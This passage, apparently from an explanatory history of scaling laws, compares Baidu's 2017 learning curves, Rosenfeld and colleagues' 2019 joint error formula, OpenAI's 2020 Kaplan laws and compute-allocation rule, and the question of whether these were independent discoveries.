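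Ng's departure could still have mattered, because it left the paper without a famous advocate inside the company. In *Focus on the future learn from the past*, he later praised the result as a precursor to OpenAI's scaling laws. It is plausible but unproven that he would have promoted it as warmly in 2017 had he stayed. The reorganisation better explains why Baidu did not act on its own results by training a very large language model. A group with new managers and no strong claim on the company's main products was badly placed to ask for the computers that this required.

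The remaining explanation is that Baidu was not one of the few laboratories, such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Google's, whose every paper researchers looked out for. That may be true, but nobody seems to have tested it, and Baidu's earlier record counts against a strong version of it. Deep Speech had drawn attention by beating Google's, Microsoft's and Apple's speech services on public data. Baidu's Californian researchers could get noticed when they had a system that beat a competitor's, which further supports the view that the scaling paper drew less attention because it had no system to demonstrate.

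### Was it neglected at all?

Some of the people involved would dispute that the results drew little attention. TWIML AI's speaker biography, *Joel Hestness*, credits Hestness's work at Baidu as the first to demonstrate predictable scaling for modern deep learning, and says it "sparked a trend" of scaling studies. If that is right, the paper had the effect its authors hoped for. Speaker biographies tend to be generous, though, and this one does not name any study that the paper inspired.

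A second argument is that the finding reached the people who could use it, whether or not they read the paper. Diamos says in the Connected Social Media transcript that Amodei, who later co-authored OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws, "really got it" while he was at Baidu. By 成's account, Amodei had left for Google well before the paper came out. If so, he would have learned of the finding from the laboratory's speech experiments, years before anyone could read the paper. This is one colleague's testimony about another, but it shows that the number of people who noticed the paper is a poor measure of the work's influence.

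The best reason to doubt that the Baidu paper was neglected is that people now misremember what it showed. Ng says his team showed that performance improves along a straight line, on logarithmic axes, as a developer scales up a model. That is closer to what OpenAI plotted in 2020 than to Baidu's learning curves. By the winter of 2022, when students in Irina Rish's course on neural scaling laws were presenting the Baidu paper by Hestness and colleagues, the subject had a name and a famous example, so it was easy to see where the paper belonged.

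A reader in 2018 had neither. Colyer's judgement that this was an excellent study of practical use to companies was a fair reading of the paper. The lack of follow-up is harder to excuse. The paper predicted that the lines would stay straight and parallel for other designs, and any laboratory with a few hundred processors could have tested this on Transformers within months.

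## What did Rosenfeld and colleagues add in 2019?

In September 2019, Rosenfeld and colleagues, a small and mostly academic group centred on MIT, followed up the Baidu study with experiments on several networks, including a Transformer. Baidu's curves showed only the error of the best model for each amount of data, so a developer could not use them to predict how well a smaller or larger model would do. Rosenfeld and colleagues also objected to the amount of computation Baidu needed to find the best model.

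Rosenfeld and colleagues wanted a formula that would predict the error for any model size and amount of data. To avoid searching for a new design at each size, they fixed in advance a rule for making a network larger or smaller, called a scaling policy. This rule usually multiplied the width of the layers by a constant and left everything else unchanged, including the learning rate. The model's size then determines its whole design, so a developer who finds the predicted error acceptable knows exactly which network to build.

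### One formula for two variables

If the data is fixed and the model grows, the error falls roughly as a power law and then levels off at a height that depends on the amount of data. If the model is fixed and the data grows, the error again falls and levels off, this time at a height set by the model. Baidu had seen similar flattening but had not written a formula for where it happens. The simplest expression with both properties is a sum:

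x(m, n) = n^-α + b × m^-β + c

- n is the amount of training data, in images or words.
- m is the size of the model, in parameters.
- α and β are the exponents for data and for model size. (Hoffmann and colleagues later used these two letters the other way round.)
- b converts between the two scales, so that the penalty for a small model and the penalty for scarce data can be added.
- c sets the irreducible error.

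The sum assumes that the data exponent is the same for models of every size, and that the model exponent is the same for every amount of data. A more general version could let both vary, but Rosenfeld and colleagues kept them constant for simplicity and said they did not claim to have found the true underlying law. Li and colleagues warn in their survey that small differences in a formula's form can imply large assumptions about how the variables interact. Here, the formula rules out a steeper learning curve for larger models, which would be a strong reason to build them.

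### Models that can only guess

The sum can't describe the flat start of a learning curve, because x grows without limit as m or n approaches zero. The group therefore put the sum inside a second formula, which they called an envelope:

error = ε₀ × x / √(x² + η²)

Here ε₀ is the error of random guessing, which is 0.999 for ImageNet. For language, where some words are far more common than others, the group estimated ε₀ from the results. The constant η (eta) sets the point at which the model starts to do better than random guessing. When x is much larger than η, the fraction is close to 1 and the error stays close to ε₀. When x is much smaller than η, the error is roughly ε₀ × x/η, which is the original sum multiplied by a constant. The paper writes the envelope with complex numbers, but the two forms are equivalent.

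Rosenfeld and colleagues chose this envelope for convenience, and Villalobos recommends two later formulas for the transitions at either end of the curve. The sum inside the envelope has lasted better, and DeepMind's 2022 law has the same form. According to Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling*, that law is the most widely applicable of DeepMind's three approaches because it estimates the loss for any model size and amount of data.

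### The experiments

The group used six collections of images and three of text.

| Data set | Contents | Full size | Network | Parameters in the largest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Pictures in 1,000 classes | 1.2 million images | ResNet-50 | 25.5 million |
| CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 | Small pictures in 10 or 100 classes | 60,000 images each | Wide ResNet | 11 to 45 million |
| DTD | Textures | 5,640 images | Wide ResNet | 11 million |
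| Aircraft | Types of aircraft | 10,000 images | Wide ResNet | 11 million |
| UCF101 | Human actions | 13,000 images | Wide ResNet | 11 million |
| Penn Treebank | News | 0.9 million words | AWD-LSTM | 20 million |
| WikiText-2 | Wikipedia articles | 2 million words | AWD-LSTM | 20 million |
| WikiText-103 | Wikipedia articles | 100 million words | Transformer-XL | 41 million |

(The counts for language models leave out the table of word embeddings, as Kaplan and colleagues also did. AWD-LSTM is a recurrent network, and Transformer-XL is a Transformer modified to handle longer passages.)

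For each data set, the group halved the data five or six times and quartered the number of parameters, usually six times. It then trained a network at every combination of data size and parameter count, for a total of 42 to 49 networks per data set. On ImageNet, the smallest network had about 1/4,096 as many parameters as the largest.

Nearly all of these networks differed only in width. On CIFAR10 the group also varied depth, by adding layers within each block, and the formula fitted about as well. On CIFAR100 it tried two more architectures, VGG and DenseNet, and trained each with both Adam and stochastic gradient descent. An equation of the same form fitted these networks too, but the paper doesn't list their exponents, so it doesn't show whether Baidu was right that better designs leave the slope unchanged.

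The formula has five constants to fit for images and six for language. The group fitted them separately for each data set by minimizing the relative difference between the predicted and measured errors. Across the nine main data sets, the mean difference was below 1% and the standard deviation below 5%. The standard deviation is more informative because overestimates and underestimates cancel out in the mean. A formula with so few constants could hardly have matched more than 40 measurements this closely unless the errors followed a regular pattern.

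### Predicting a large run from small ones

Fitting known results is easier than predicting new ones, so the group also fitted the formula to small runs alone and used it to predict the results of larger ones. For ImageNet, it fitted only the 20 runs on the paper's grid that used at most a sixteenth of ResNet-50's parameters and an eighth of the pictures. If compute is proportional to model size times data, those 20 runs together took about 2% of the compute needed to train the full network once on the full data set.

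Rosenfeld and colleagues then used the formula to predict results for the six combinations in which both the model and the data were larger. The mean relative difference between the predicted and measured results was 4.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.7%. In a similar test on WikiText-103, the mean was 0.5% and the standard deviation was 1.7%.

The paper gives the constants from its fit to all the ImageNet runs, and they show how the calculation works: α = 0.75, β = 0.61, b = 0.76, c = 3.63 and η = 18.5. The paper doesn't state the units of m and n, but the constants give sensible errors if both are fractions of the full size. For a sixteenth of the model and an eighth of the data:

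- The data term is 8^0.75, or 4.8.
- The model term is 0.76 × 16^0.61, or 4.1.
- Adding the constant of 3.6 gives x = 12.5.
- The envelope turns this into an error of 0.999 × 12.5 / √(12.5² + 18.5²), or 56%.

At full size the two terms shrink to 1 and 0.76, x falls to 5.4, and the error comes out at 28%.

| Share of the full model | Share of the full data | Error from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 1/8 | 56% |
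| All | 1/8 | 44% |
| 1/16 | All | 43% |
| All | All | 28% |

A developer who enlarged only the model would still be wrong 44% of the time, and one who enlarged only the data 43%.

Without the envelope, the same constants would give an impossible error rate of about 800% for the smallest network on the smallest portion of ImageNet. The envelope brings this down to 99.1%, just below the 99.9% of random guessing.

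A prediction that is off by 4.5% of 28% is off by about 1.3 percentage points. That is accurate enough for deciding whether a large run is worth its cost, but not always for choosing between two good designs. The method also predicts poorly when the networks used for fitting are still close to guessing, as happened on Aircraft, DTD and UCF101, the three smallest image collections.

The fixed training settings are a more serious limitation. Baidu had found that its largest models often needed a new batch size and learning rate to stay on the trend. Rosenfeld and colleagues kept the settings constant and acknowledged that they had shown their result only for that case. They suspected that a developer could write a rule for changing the settings with scale, but left this to future work.

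### How large should the model be?

The formula can also estimate the largest model worth training on a given amount of data. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest enlarging the model only until the penalty for its size has fallen to, for example, a tenth of the penalty for limited data. This size grows as n^(α/β), where n is the amount of data. With the ImageNet constants, ten times the data would justify a model about 17 times as large, whereas Baidu's image exponent of 0.57 gives a model only 3.7 times as large.

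The two groups measured different things. Baidu looked for the model size with the lowest validation error and removed weight decay, so its larger models could overfit. Rosenfeld and colleagues kept weight decay for images, and in their formula a larger model never does worse. Still, given the gap between the two numbers, neither should be treated as a general rule for sizing a network.

The paper did not plot error against compute or test how to divide a fixed budget, but its discussion came close to the second question. It asked which combination of model and data reaches a given error with the least compute, assuming a fixed number of passes through the data. Making the model 1% larger cuts its penalty by about β%, and adding 1% more data cuts the data penalty by about α%. Both cost the same extra compute. At the cheapest combination they must therefore bring the same improvement:

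α × n^-α = β × b × m^-β

The best model size therefore grows as compute to the power α/(α + β). Rosenfeld and colleagues gave the condition but did not work out this growth rate, although it can be calculated from their fitted exponents. For ten times the compute, the model should be 3.7 times as large using the exponents for WikiText-103, 5.1 times using those for Penn Treebank, and 6.6 times using those for WikiText-2. OpenAI recommended 5.5 times in January 2020, and DeepMind recommended a little over three times in 2022.

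The three estimates are too scattered to support either recommendation. They also come from networks trained on the same small collections of text many times over, whereas a large language model is trained on most of its data about once. But anyone who read the discussion in 2019 had the equation for dividing a budget and could have fitted it to larger models.

### The conference paper and the thesis

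Rosenfeld and colleagues published the work at ICLR 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, so unlike Baidu's paper it went through peer review. Rosenfeld's MIT doctoral thesis, *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), reprinted the results and extended them to pruning, which shrinks a trained network by deleting some of its weights. In the method he studied, a developer deletes the 20% of weights closest to zero, resets the rest to their values from early in training, trains again, and repeats the cycle. The error of the pruned networks was also predictable, and different combinations of depth, width and share of weights kept could give the same error.

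In his thesis, Rosenfeld also investigated where the error comes from. One possibility is that a network of limited size can't represent the true pattern in the data, however well it is trained. To test this, he trained a "teacher" network on one part of CIFAR10 and used it to label the other part, then trained "student" networks of various sizes on those labels. The larger students had enough capacity to copy the teacher exactly, but their errors still followed the 2019 formula. He concluded that most of the error came from having too few examples and from imperfect training. In the last chapter, he conjectures that a better kind of learner could reach the error floor with a finite amount of data, which would break the power law.

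In his thesis, Rosenfeld describes OpenAI's 2020 paper as following his own and presenting "very similar results" for language at a much larger scale. His group's largest language model had 41 million parameters, while GPT-2, announced by OpenAI in February 2019, had 1.5 billion, about 37 times as many. The 2019 formula had predicted the performance of a 41-million-parameter Transformer from smaller ones, but the team had not tested it on models the size of GPT-2 or larger.

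## What did OpenAI's 2020 laws say, and what did they recommend?

In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published power laws for Transformer language models up to the size of GPT-2. They used the laws to work out how a developer should use a growing compute budget. They advised putting most of the increase into a larger model, training it on only a little more text, and ending training long before the model stopped improving.

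### The experiments

OpenAI trained its models on WebText2, a collection of text from web pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least three. It took that score as a rough sign that someone had found the page interesting or useful. It set aside 660 million of the 22.9 billion tokens for testing. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the training sets ranged from 22 million tokens to the whole collection.

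A standard run had 250,000 updates, each based on 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, so a model processed about 131 billion tokens and went through the collection nearly six times. The learning rate rose over the first 3,000 updates, then fell along a cosine curve to zero by the end of the run.

The group tried other schedules on a model with 3 million parameters and concluded that the choice hardly mattered, as long as the learning rate was high enough overall and ended near zero. It noted that runs that stop early might be able to use higher learning rates, but did not test this. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind later called the fixed schedule a flaw in the analysis.

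Kaplan and colleagues also varied the shape of the network while holding the number of parameters roughly constant. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Because shape mattered so little, they could describe a Transformer by its parameter count alone. The type of network mattered more. LSTMs, the recurrent design that Baidu had used, predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as Transformers did but did worse on the later ones.

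### Three laws with one variable each

When only one resource limits the model, the loss follows a power law in that resource:

- L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076
- L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095
- L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050, with C in petaflop/s-days

| Limiting resource | How OpenAI measured the law | Fall in loss from ten times as much | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Models of many sizes, trained almost until they stopped improving on all the text | 16% | about 9,000 times |
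| Tokens | One model of about 700 million parameters, trained on portions of the text until its test loss stopped falling | 20% | about 1,500 times |
| Compute | The lowest loss that any model had reached for each amount of compute | 11% | about a million times |

The compute law uses measurements from the middle of training as well as the end. Each run gives a loss for every amount of compute used, and OpenAI kept the model with the lowest loss at each amount. Correcting for batch size lowered the exponent from 0.057 to 0.050.

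These slopes are very shallow. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) points out that OpenAI's graphs hide this, because their logarithmic axes are stretched so that every line runs from corner to corner. It describes the laws as evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". Kaplan and colleagues also acknowledged the diminishing returns.

### One law for model size and data

To describe a model limited by both its size and its data, the group combined two of the laws:

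L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

The fitted values were α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10^13 and D_c = 1.8 × 10^13. Like the formula of Rosenfeld and colleagues, this formula adds a penalty for model size to a penalty for data. Unlike theirs, it raises the sum to a power and has no term for irreducible loss. It reduces to the law for parameters when data is unlimited, and to the law for tokens when model size is unlimited.

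The formula fitted well except on the smallest portion of text, about 20 million tokens, which a model read through in only 40 updates. Its main use was to show how much text a model needs to avoid overfitting, meaning that it learns peculiarities of its training text that don't carry over to new text:

D ≥ 5,000 × N^0.74

A model with a billion parameters needs about 23 billion tokens, roughly the whole of WebText2. A model eight times as large needs about five times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues cautioned that following this rule would not usually make the best use of compute, so they based their advice on allocating compute on a different formula.

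### How the group derived its budget rule

The derivation starts with the batch size. A larger batch gives a more reliable estimate of how to adjust the parameters, so the model needs fewer updates. Above a certain size, called the critical batch size, extra examples barely improve the estimate, and most of the additional compute is wasted. Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI had studied this limit in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018). The critical batch size varied between tasks, from 20 examples for a small image network to more than 10 million.

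Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's critical batch size depends on the loss the model has reached and not directly on its number of parameters. It doubles each time the loss falls by about 13%. Training at this size takes twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum compute. The group could use these relations to estimate, for each run at a fixed batch size, the fewest updates and the least compute that would have given the same loss.

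It then fitted a law for model size and training length, assuming plentiful data:

L(N, S) = (6.5 × 10^13 / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

Here S is the minimum number of updates. The term containing N is the loss the model would reach if training never stopped, and the term containing S is the extra loss from stopping.

With a fixed budget, a larger model gets fewer updates. By the same reasoning as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' condition, the budget is best divided when 1% more parameters and 1% more updates would reduce the loss by the same amount. Since 1% more parameters cuts the size term by about 0.08% and 1% more updates cuts the stopping penalty by 0.76%, this happens when the stopping penalty is about a tenth of the size term. Keeping this balance as the budget grows determines how fast model size, batch size and updates should each increase.

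By this calculation, the best model size grows as C^0.71. The group also read the answer directly from its runs, by finding which model had the lowest loss at each level of compute, and got the figures it recommended:

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

The match between 0.71 and 0.73 is weaker evidence than it would be if the two numbers didn't come from the same training runs. The calculation is also sensitive to rounding, and the published exponents give 0.68.

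### What to do with a hundred times the compute

Under the 2020 laws, a developer with 100 times the compute should train a model about 29 times as large (100^0.73) on about 3.5 times as many tokens (100^0.27). Nearly all the extra tokens should go into larger batches, which many processors can handle at once. The batch size grows about threefold and the number of updates by only 15%, so with enough processors the run need not take much longer.

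The fitted constants also give absolute sizes:

| Minimum compute (petaflop/s-days) | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 billion | 20 billion | 15 |
| 100 | 37 billion | 69 billion | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 trillion | 240 billion | 0.2 |

(A run at the critical batch size uses twice the compute shown.)

Only the top row is within the range of models the group trained. Because the model grows much faster than the data, the number of tokens per parameter keeps falling, and a trillion-parameter model would have only a fifth of a token per parameter. Kaplan and colleagues summed up their view as "Big models may be more important than big data."

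*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this advice seems to conflict with the single-variable laws, in which the loss falls faster with data (0.095) than with parameters (0.076). Those exponents alone do favour a larger model, but only slightly, because the quantity with the smaller exponent should grow faster. The strong preference for size comes from the law for training steps, in which the penalty for stopping early shrinks so quickly that a few more updates are enough.

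### Why stop before convergence?

A model converges when further training no longer improves it much. OpenAI's rule was to stop training while the loss was still about 10% above the level where it would settle. That is a large gap on these curves, since lowering the loss by that much through size alone would take a model about 3.5 times as large.

Stopping training early saves compute because a model improves more slowly the longer it trains. Larger models also learn more from each token, so they reach a given loss in fewer updates. Compute spent on the late, slow stage of training a small model would therefore reduce loss more if it were used for the early stage of training a larger one.

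Kaplan and colleagues compared their rule with ordinary practice, which they estimated was to train a model to within 2% of its converged loss. A run that followed the rule reached the same loss with a model 2.7 times as large, but it made 7.7 times fewer updates and used 65% less compute.

A model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size could reach the same loss with at most 20% more compute. The group pointed out that a developer might prefer the smaller end of that range, because a smaller model takes less compute to run.

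### How GPT-3 reflected the advice

In May 2020, Brown and colleagues described GPT-3 as the largest of eight models, which ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. All eight trained on 300 billion tokens, so the smallest had 2,400 tokens per parameter and the largest 1.7. The family as a whole did not follow the budget rule, which would have given the small models much less text. OpenAI trained models of different sizes to test whether loss followed the power law and whether performance on language tasks improved in the same way.

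Brown and colleagues write that, based on the 2020 scaling-law analysis, they trained "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". In their list of contributions, they credit Kaplan and McCandlish with predicting that a giant language model would keep improving, and with using the laws to guide decisions about model size and data. The team also measured the noise in training updates to help choose batch sizes, which reached 3.2 million tokens for the largest model.

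"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, does not show a calculation that leads to 175 billion parameters or 300 billion tokens. For GPT-3's budget of 3,640 petaflop/s-days, and assuming training at the critical batch size, the constants published with the scaling laws suggest a model of roughly 300 billion parameters trained on 150 billion tokens. GPT-3 was little more than half that size and trained on twice as much text. This comparison is rough because the constants are rounded and come from a different collection of text, but it suggests that OpenAI followed the general direction of the advice without applying the formula strictly.

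Later descriptions tend to tie GPT-3 more closely to the scaling laws. An OpenAI paper from October 2020 describes the GPT-3 work only as "partially motivated" by them, whereas *Agentic Large Language Models* presents GPT-3 as a result of the rule that models should grow faster than data. That is a reasonable inference about why GPT-3 was so large, but Brown and colleagues do not say that the rule determined its size.

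Training GPT-3 also tested the compute law beyond the range of the original experiments. The loss followed the power law for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with at most a slight bend.

### The laws contradict one another at large scale

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their laws could not all hold indefinitely. If the best model size grows with compute, C, as C^0.73, the training text must grow as C^0.54 to avoid overfitting, but under their rule for allocating compute it grows only as C^0.27.

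The same conflict appears in the predicted losses. Under the compute law, the loss falls with an exponent of 0.050. But if the text grows as slowly as the budget rule recommends, the loss under the data law falls with an exponent of only about 0.03. The two predictions must eventually cross, and beyond that point the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law does.

The group estimated that the two trends would cross at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, with around a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7. The compute, parameter and token figures could each be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The group conjectured that the crossing might be where a Transformer has extracted all the reliable information in text, in which case 1.7 would be a rough estimate of the irreducible loss.

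Kaplan and colleagues described the crossing as many orders of magnitude away, which was true of the models they had trained. GPT-3, which appeared four months later, used more than a third of the compute at which they predicted the crossing.

A more mundane explanation for the crossing is that one of the exponents was wrong. OpenAI's combined law gives some reason to suspect the budget rule. If the model reads each token once and the developer divides the compute budget to minimize L(N, D), the best model size grows as about C^0.57 and the data as C^0.43. With a hundred times the compute, the best model would then be 14 times as large and train on 7 times as much text. OpenAI had fitted the combined law to models that reread a limited supply of text, so it was not meant for this calculation, but 14 is still far below the 29 that the budget rule gives.

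### Images, video and mathematics

Nine months after the first paper, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to other kinds of data. The researchers turned the data into sequences of tokens that a Transformer could predict one at a time. In a small picture, for instance, each pixel became three tokens, one for each colour. For mathematics, a program generated problems in subjects such as algebra and probability, and the researchers measured the loss only on the answers.

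This time the formula included a floor:

L = L_∞ + (x₀/x)^α

L_∞ is the irreducible loss, and x is the model size or the compute.

| Data | Exponent for model size | Exponent for compute | Growth of best model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, from the earlier papers | 0.070 | 0.048 | C^0.73 |
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 0.24 | 0.19 | C^0.64 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.13 | 0.10 | C^0.65 |
| Video | 0.24 | 0.14 | C^0.71 |
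| Mathematics | 0.16 | 0.17 | C^0.69 |

The language exponents differ from the others partly because they describe the whole loss, while the others describe only the reducible part. Even with GPT-3's results, the group could not find a meaningful value for the irreducible loss in language.

The exponents for loss varied widely, but the exponent for the best model size stayed near 0.7, which Henighan and colleagues had not expected. They concluded that data should grow only as about N^0.4. This agreed with the 2020 budget rule but was not an independent check of it. The same laboratory used similar training schedules and again picked the best models from curves recorded during training, so a bias in the method could have produced the same error for every kind of data. Henighan and colleagues also cautioned that they had not yet trained models at a scale where the rule called for far fewer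 tokens than parameters.

Henighan and colleagues ran two further experiments to test whether a lower loss is useful. In the first, they retrained their image generators to classify pictures. Classification error kept falling with model size even where the loss on generating images was close to its floor, so the last small improvements in loss evidently still mattered. In the second, on mathematics, larger models did better on problems harder than any they had trained on, but only because they had reached a lower training loss. Models of different sizes with the same training loss did about equally well.

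Henighan and colleagues found the same contradiction between the compute and data laws for images. Changing the exponent for the best model size by 5% greatly shifted the point where the two laws cross. They suggested that small models use data less efficiently than larger ones, which makes the compute law look steeper than it can remain. Once that inefficiency is gone, the loss would follow the data law, and the best balance between parameters and tokens might change. They did not test this hypothesis.

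### What was new in 2020

*What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) credits Kaplan and colleagues with being the first to systematically observe power laws linking a language model's performance to parameters, data and compute, and with proposing rules for dividing a compute budget. Baidu, and then Rosenfeld and colleagues, had already published parts of this, so the credit is fair if it is for the combination.

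OpenAI's larger change was to treat compute as a variable. Its curves showed the loss at every stage of training, so researchers could compare a small model trained for a long time with a large one trained briefly, which Baidu's measurements had not allowed. These comparisons led to a numerical rule that laboratories could use to allocate a compute budget.

OpenAI also reported some trends over more than seven orders of magnitude, a far wider range than anyone had covered before. The compute law covered eight orders of magnitude and the parameter law six, but the data law covered only a little over two, about the same as Baidu's word models in 2017. The evidence was therefore weakest on how much a model gains from more text.

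## Were these papers independent discoveries?

Two groups that publish the same finding may have discovered it independently, one may have read the other's work, or a researcher may have taken the idea to a new employer. These explanations can overlap. OpenAI's researchers had read Baidu's 2017 study by the time they published their scaling laws, and one of them, Dario Amodei, had worked at Baidu before that study existed.

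The answer also differs among the three claims. Several groups had seen error fall predictably as data grew, some long before 2017. The belief that scale would be worth the money probably reached OpenAI partly through Amodei. OpenAI seems to have worked out its rule for dividing a compute budget on its own.

### Learning curves before 2017

Theorists predicted power laws for learning curves in the early 1990s. They used methods from statistical mechanics, which explains the behaviour of a gas through averages over its molecules, to calculate the average error of an idealised learner over all the data it might be given. Hestness and colleagues recount that Amari and colleagues derived exponents of -0.5, -1 or -2, depending on their assumptions about the problem. Ten times the data would cut the error by 68%, 90% or 99%, whereas it cut the loss of Baidu's word models by 14%.

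In 1993, Cortes and colleagues at Bell Labs put the idea to practical use. They were working with 60,000 examples, and testing one change to a leading network on all of them could take three weeks. To save time, people compared designs on a small part of the data and assumed the best one would also be best on all of it, which isn't always true. Cortes and colleagues instead fitted power laws to the training and test errors and used them to predict how well a design would perform on a large data set.

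Baidu's researchers offered developers much the same tool 24 years after the Bell Labs paper. They do not mention that paper in their review of earlier learning-curve studies, and neither Rosenfeld and colleagues nor Kaplan and colleagues cite it. If none of them knew of it, they reinvented part of its method. But researchers also leave out papers they have read, so a missing citation is only weak evidence of independent discovery.

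Hestness and colleagues at Baidu knew of a 2001 study by Michele Banko and Eric Brill, who trained programs to choose between commonly confused words on portions of a billion-word collection. They described its method as similar to their own and its errors as apparently following a power law. They also estimated from its results that model size grew as the 0.72 power of the amount of data, within the range they measured for their own word models.

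The most direct forerunner was Baidu's own paper on its speech recognition system, Deep Speech 2. Amodei was a co-author. The Deep Speech 2 team trained a network of 68 million parameters on different amounts of speech, and its word error rate fell as a power law with the amount of data. The 2017 group used the same design on 11,940 hours of recordings from the earlier project, but let the network grow with the data. In the new tests, ten times as much speech halved the share of wrong characters. The 2017 paper therefore extended an experiment the laboratory had already run, and added three other fields.

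Where others saw a power law, Sun and colleagues concluded from their 2017 study of image classification that accuracy rises with the logarithm of the amount of data. This means every tenfold increase in data adds the same number of percentage points, whereas under a power law it removes the same fraction of the remaining error.

A logarithmic curve and a power law are hard to tell apart over a short range. Suppose a model is wrong 40% of the time, and ten times the data lowers this to 34%. After another tenfold increase, the logarithmic curve gives 28% and the power law 28.9%. After a total increase of a millionfold, they give 4% and 15%, and one more tenfold increase would take the logarithmic curve below zero.

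Hestness and colleagues called the logarithmic reading curious. Kaplan and colleagues later tried both logarithmic and power-law curves on their language results and found that power laws fitted much better. Before anyone at OpenAI worked on the question, researchers had a good deal of evidence that error falls smoothly with data, but they had not agreed on the shape of the curve or shown that it was common to many fields. Baidu's best claim to originality is the breadth of its measurements. Its researchers wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, they were the first to measure these trends across a broad range of applications and models.

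### Rosenfeld and colleagues built on Baidu's work

Rosenfeld and colleagues describe the Baidu paper as the most relevant to their own, and present their formula as a way to do what it could not. Their claim that error falls predictably therefore extended a published result. The two papers have no authors in common, so there is no sign that anyone carried the idea from one group to the other.

Besides Baidu's paper, they cite a 2015 study of how much data a medical imaging system needs, a 2017 study of machine translation, and a 2018 method for predicting accuracy on large data sets from small pilot samples. All three found a power law relating error to the amount of data. The medical study came out two years before Baidu's paper, whose review of earlier experiments does not mention it. Several groups seem to have found this regularity separately, because anyone who trained a model on portions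 of a data set and plotted error against the amount of data on logarithmic axes could see it.

We can't tell from the published text when the group first read Baidu's study. The group thanks its anonymous reviewers, so it had revised the paper since the first version of September 2019 and could have added or expanded the comparison with Baidu's study then. It seems more likely that the group knew the work from the start, because it designed its whole method to avoid Baidu's compute-heavy searches.

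Baidu's paper had no condition like theirs for dividing a compute budget. They introduced it as an example of how a developer could use the formula, and said it mattered because efficient computing is important for practical and environmental reasons. They hoped developers could avoid expensive experiments, but did not argue that much larger models were worth building.

### Did OpenAI know of Rosenfeld's formula?

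Kaplan and colleagues mention Rosenfeld's paper twice in their related work section, and the two mentions don't fit together well. In a footnote, they say that the paper appeared after they had completed their own work. In the main text, they call it "very recent work" that fits a formula similar to theirs. They also list it twice in their references, as if it were two papers. The most likely explanation is that they added it late, in more than one round of editing.

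Rosenfeld's paper came out in September 2019 and OpenAI's in January 2020, so if the footnote is accurate, OpenAI had finished its work about four months before publishing it. OpenAI collected its text from links posted no later than October 2018, and its largest models were no bigger than GPT-2, which it had announced in February 2019, so it could well have run the experiments by September.

But the researchers were still writing after that, because they cite Google's October 2019 paper on the T5 language model. So "completed" can refer to the experiments and perhaps the main fits, but not to the paper. The footnote is the only direct evidence, and it comes from people with an interest in the answer. Dated drafts or experiment logs from OpenAI could settle the matter.

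The formulas support the footnote. OpenAI's formula lacks the term for irreducible error that Rosenfeld's includes. A group that had started from Rosenfeld's formula would have had little reason to drop that term, particularly since Kaplan and colleagues agreed that the loss must level off at some point. OpenAI instead combined its own separate laws for model size and data.

The two groups also approached the budget question differently. Rosenfeld and colleagues weighed model size against data, while OpenAI's calculation depends on the number of updates and the batch size, which Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei had been studying since at least 2018. Kaplan and colleagues compare Rosenfeld's predictions of loss with their own but don't mention his condition for dividing a budget. They do acknowledge parallels between their advice on compute and *One Epoch Is All You Need*, a June 2019 paper by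 Aran Komatsuzaki.

Independent discovery best explains why both papers contain the joint formula and the budget calculation. Rosenfeld and colleagues published first, but if OpenAI's account is right, the order of publication shows only which group released its results sooner.

DeepMind's 2022 budget rule was not an independent discovery, because Hoffmann and colleagues were openly re-examining OpenAI's advice. Their formula resembles Rosenfeld's, but that is weak evidence that they borrowed it, since two power laws plus a constant is about the simplest expression that levels off as either model size or data grows alone.

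### What OpenAI took from Baidu

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI knew Baidu's published work by January 2020. They cite both the 2017 study and the 2019 projections, and call them "perhaps the closest to ours in the literature". They can't have believed they were the first to find a power law between a neural network's error and its training data. It's unclear when they read the Baidu papers. They could have started from them, or found them while looking for related work near the end.

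They also pointed out a result on which the two groups disagreed. Baidu found that the size of the best-fitting word model grows as the 0.69 to 0.78 power of the amount of data. OpenAI found that the amount of data must grow as the 0.74 power of model size. The similar exponents are easy to misread, because Baidu's gives model size from data and OpenAI's gives data from model size. For a model ten times as large, Baidu's lower exponent implies about 28 times as much text, while OpenAI's rule requires 5.5 times as much.

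Part of the gap arises because the two groups asked different questions. Baidu looked for the model size that did best on a fixed amount of text, while OpenAI looked for the amount of text at which a model of a given size loses little to overfitting. OpenAI made its own measurements rather than applying Baidu's exponents to Transformers.

Kaplan and colleagues do not cite Deep Speech 2, although Amodei co-wrote both papers. They also do not cite the companion paper on training steps by Ardalani and colleagues, which was the closest Baidu came to OpenAI's argument for stopping training early. Nothing in the Kaplan paper suggests that the budget rule came from Baidu.

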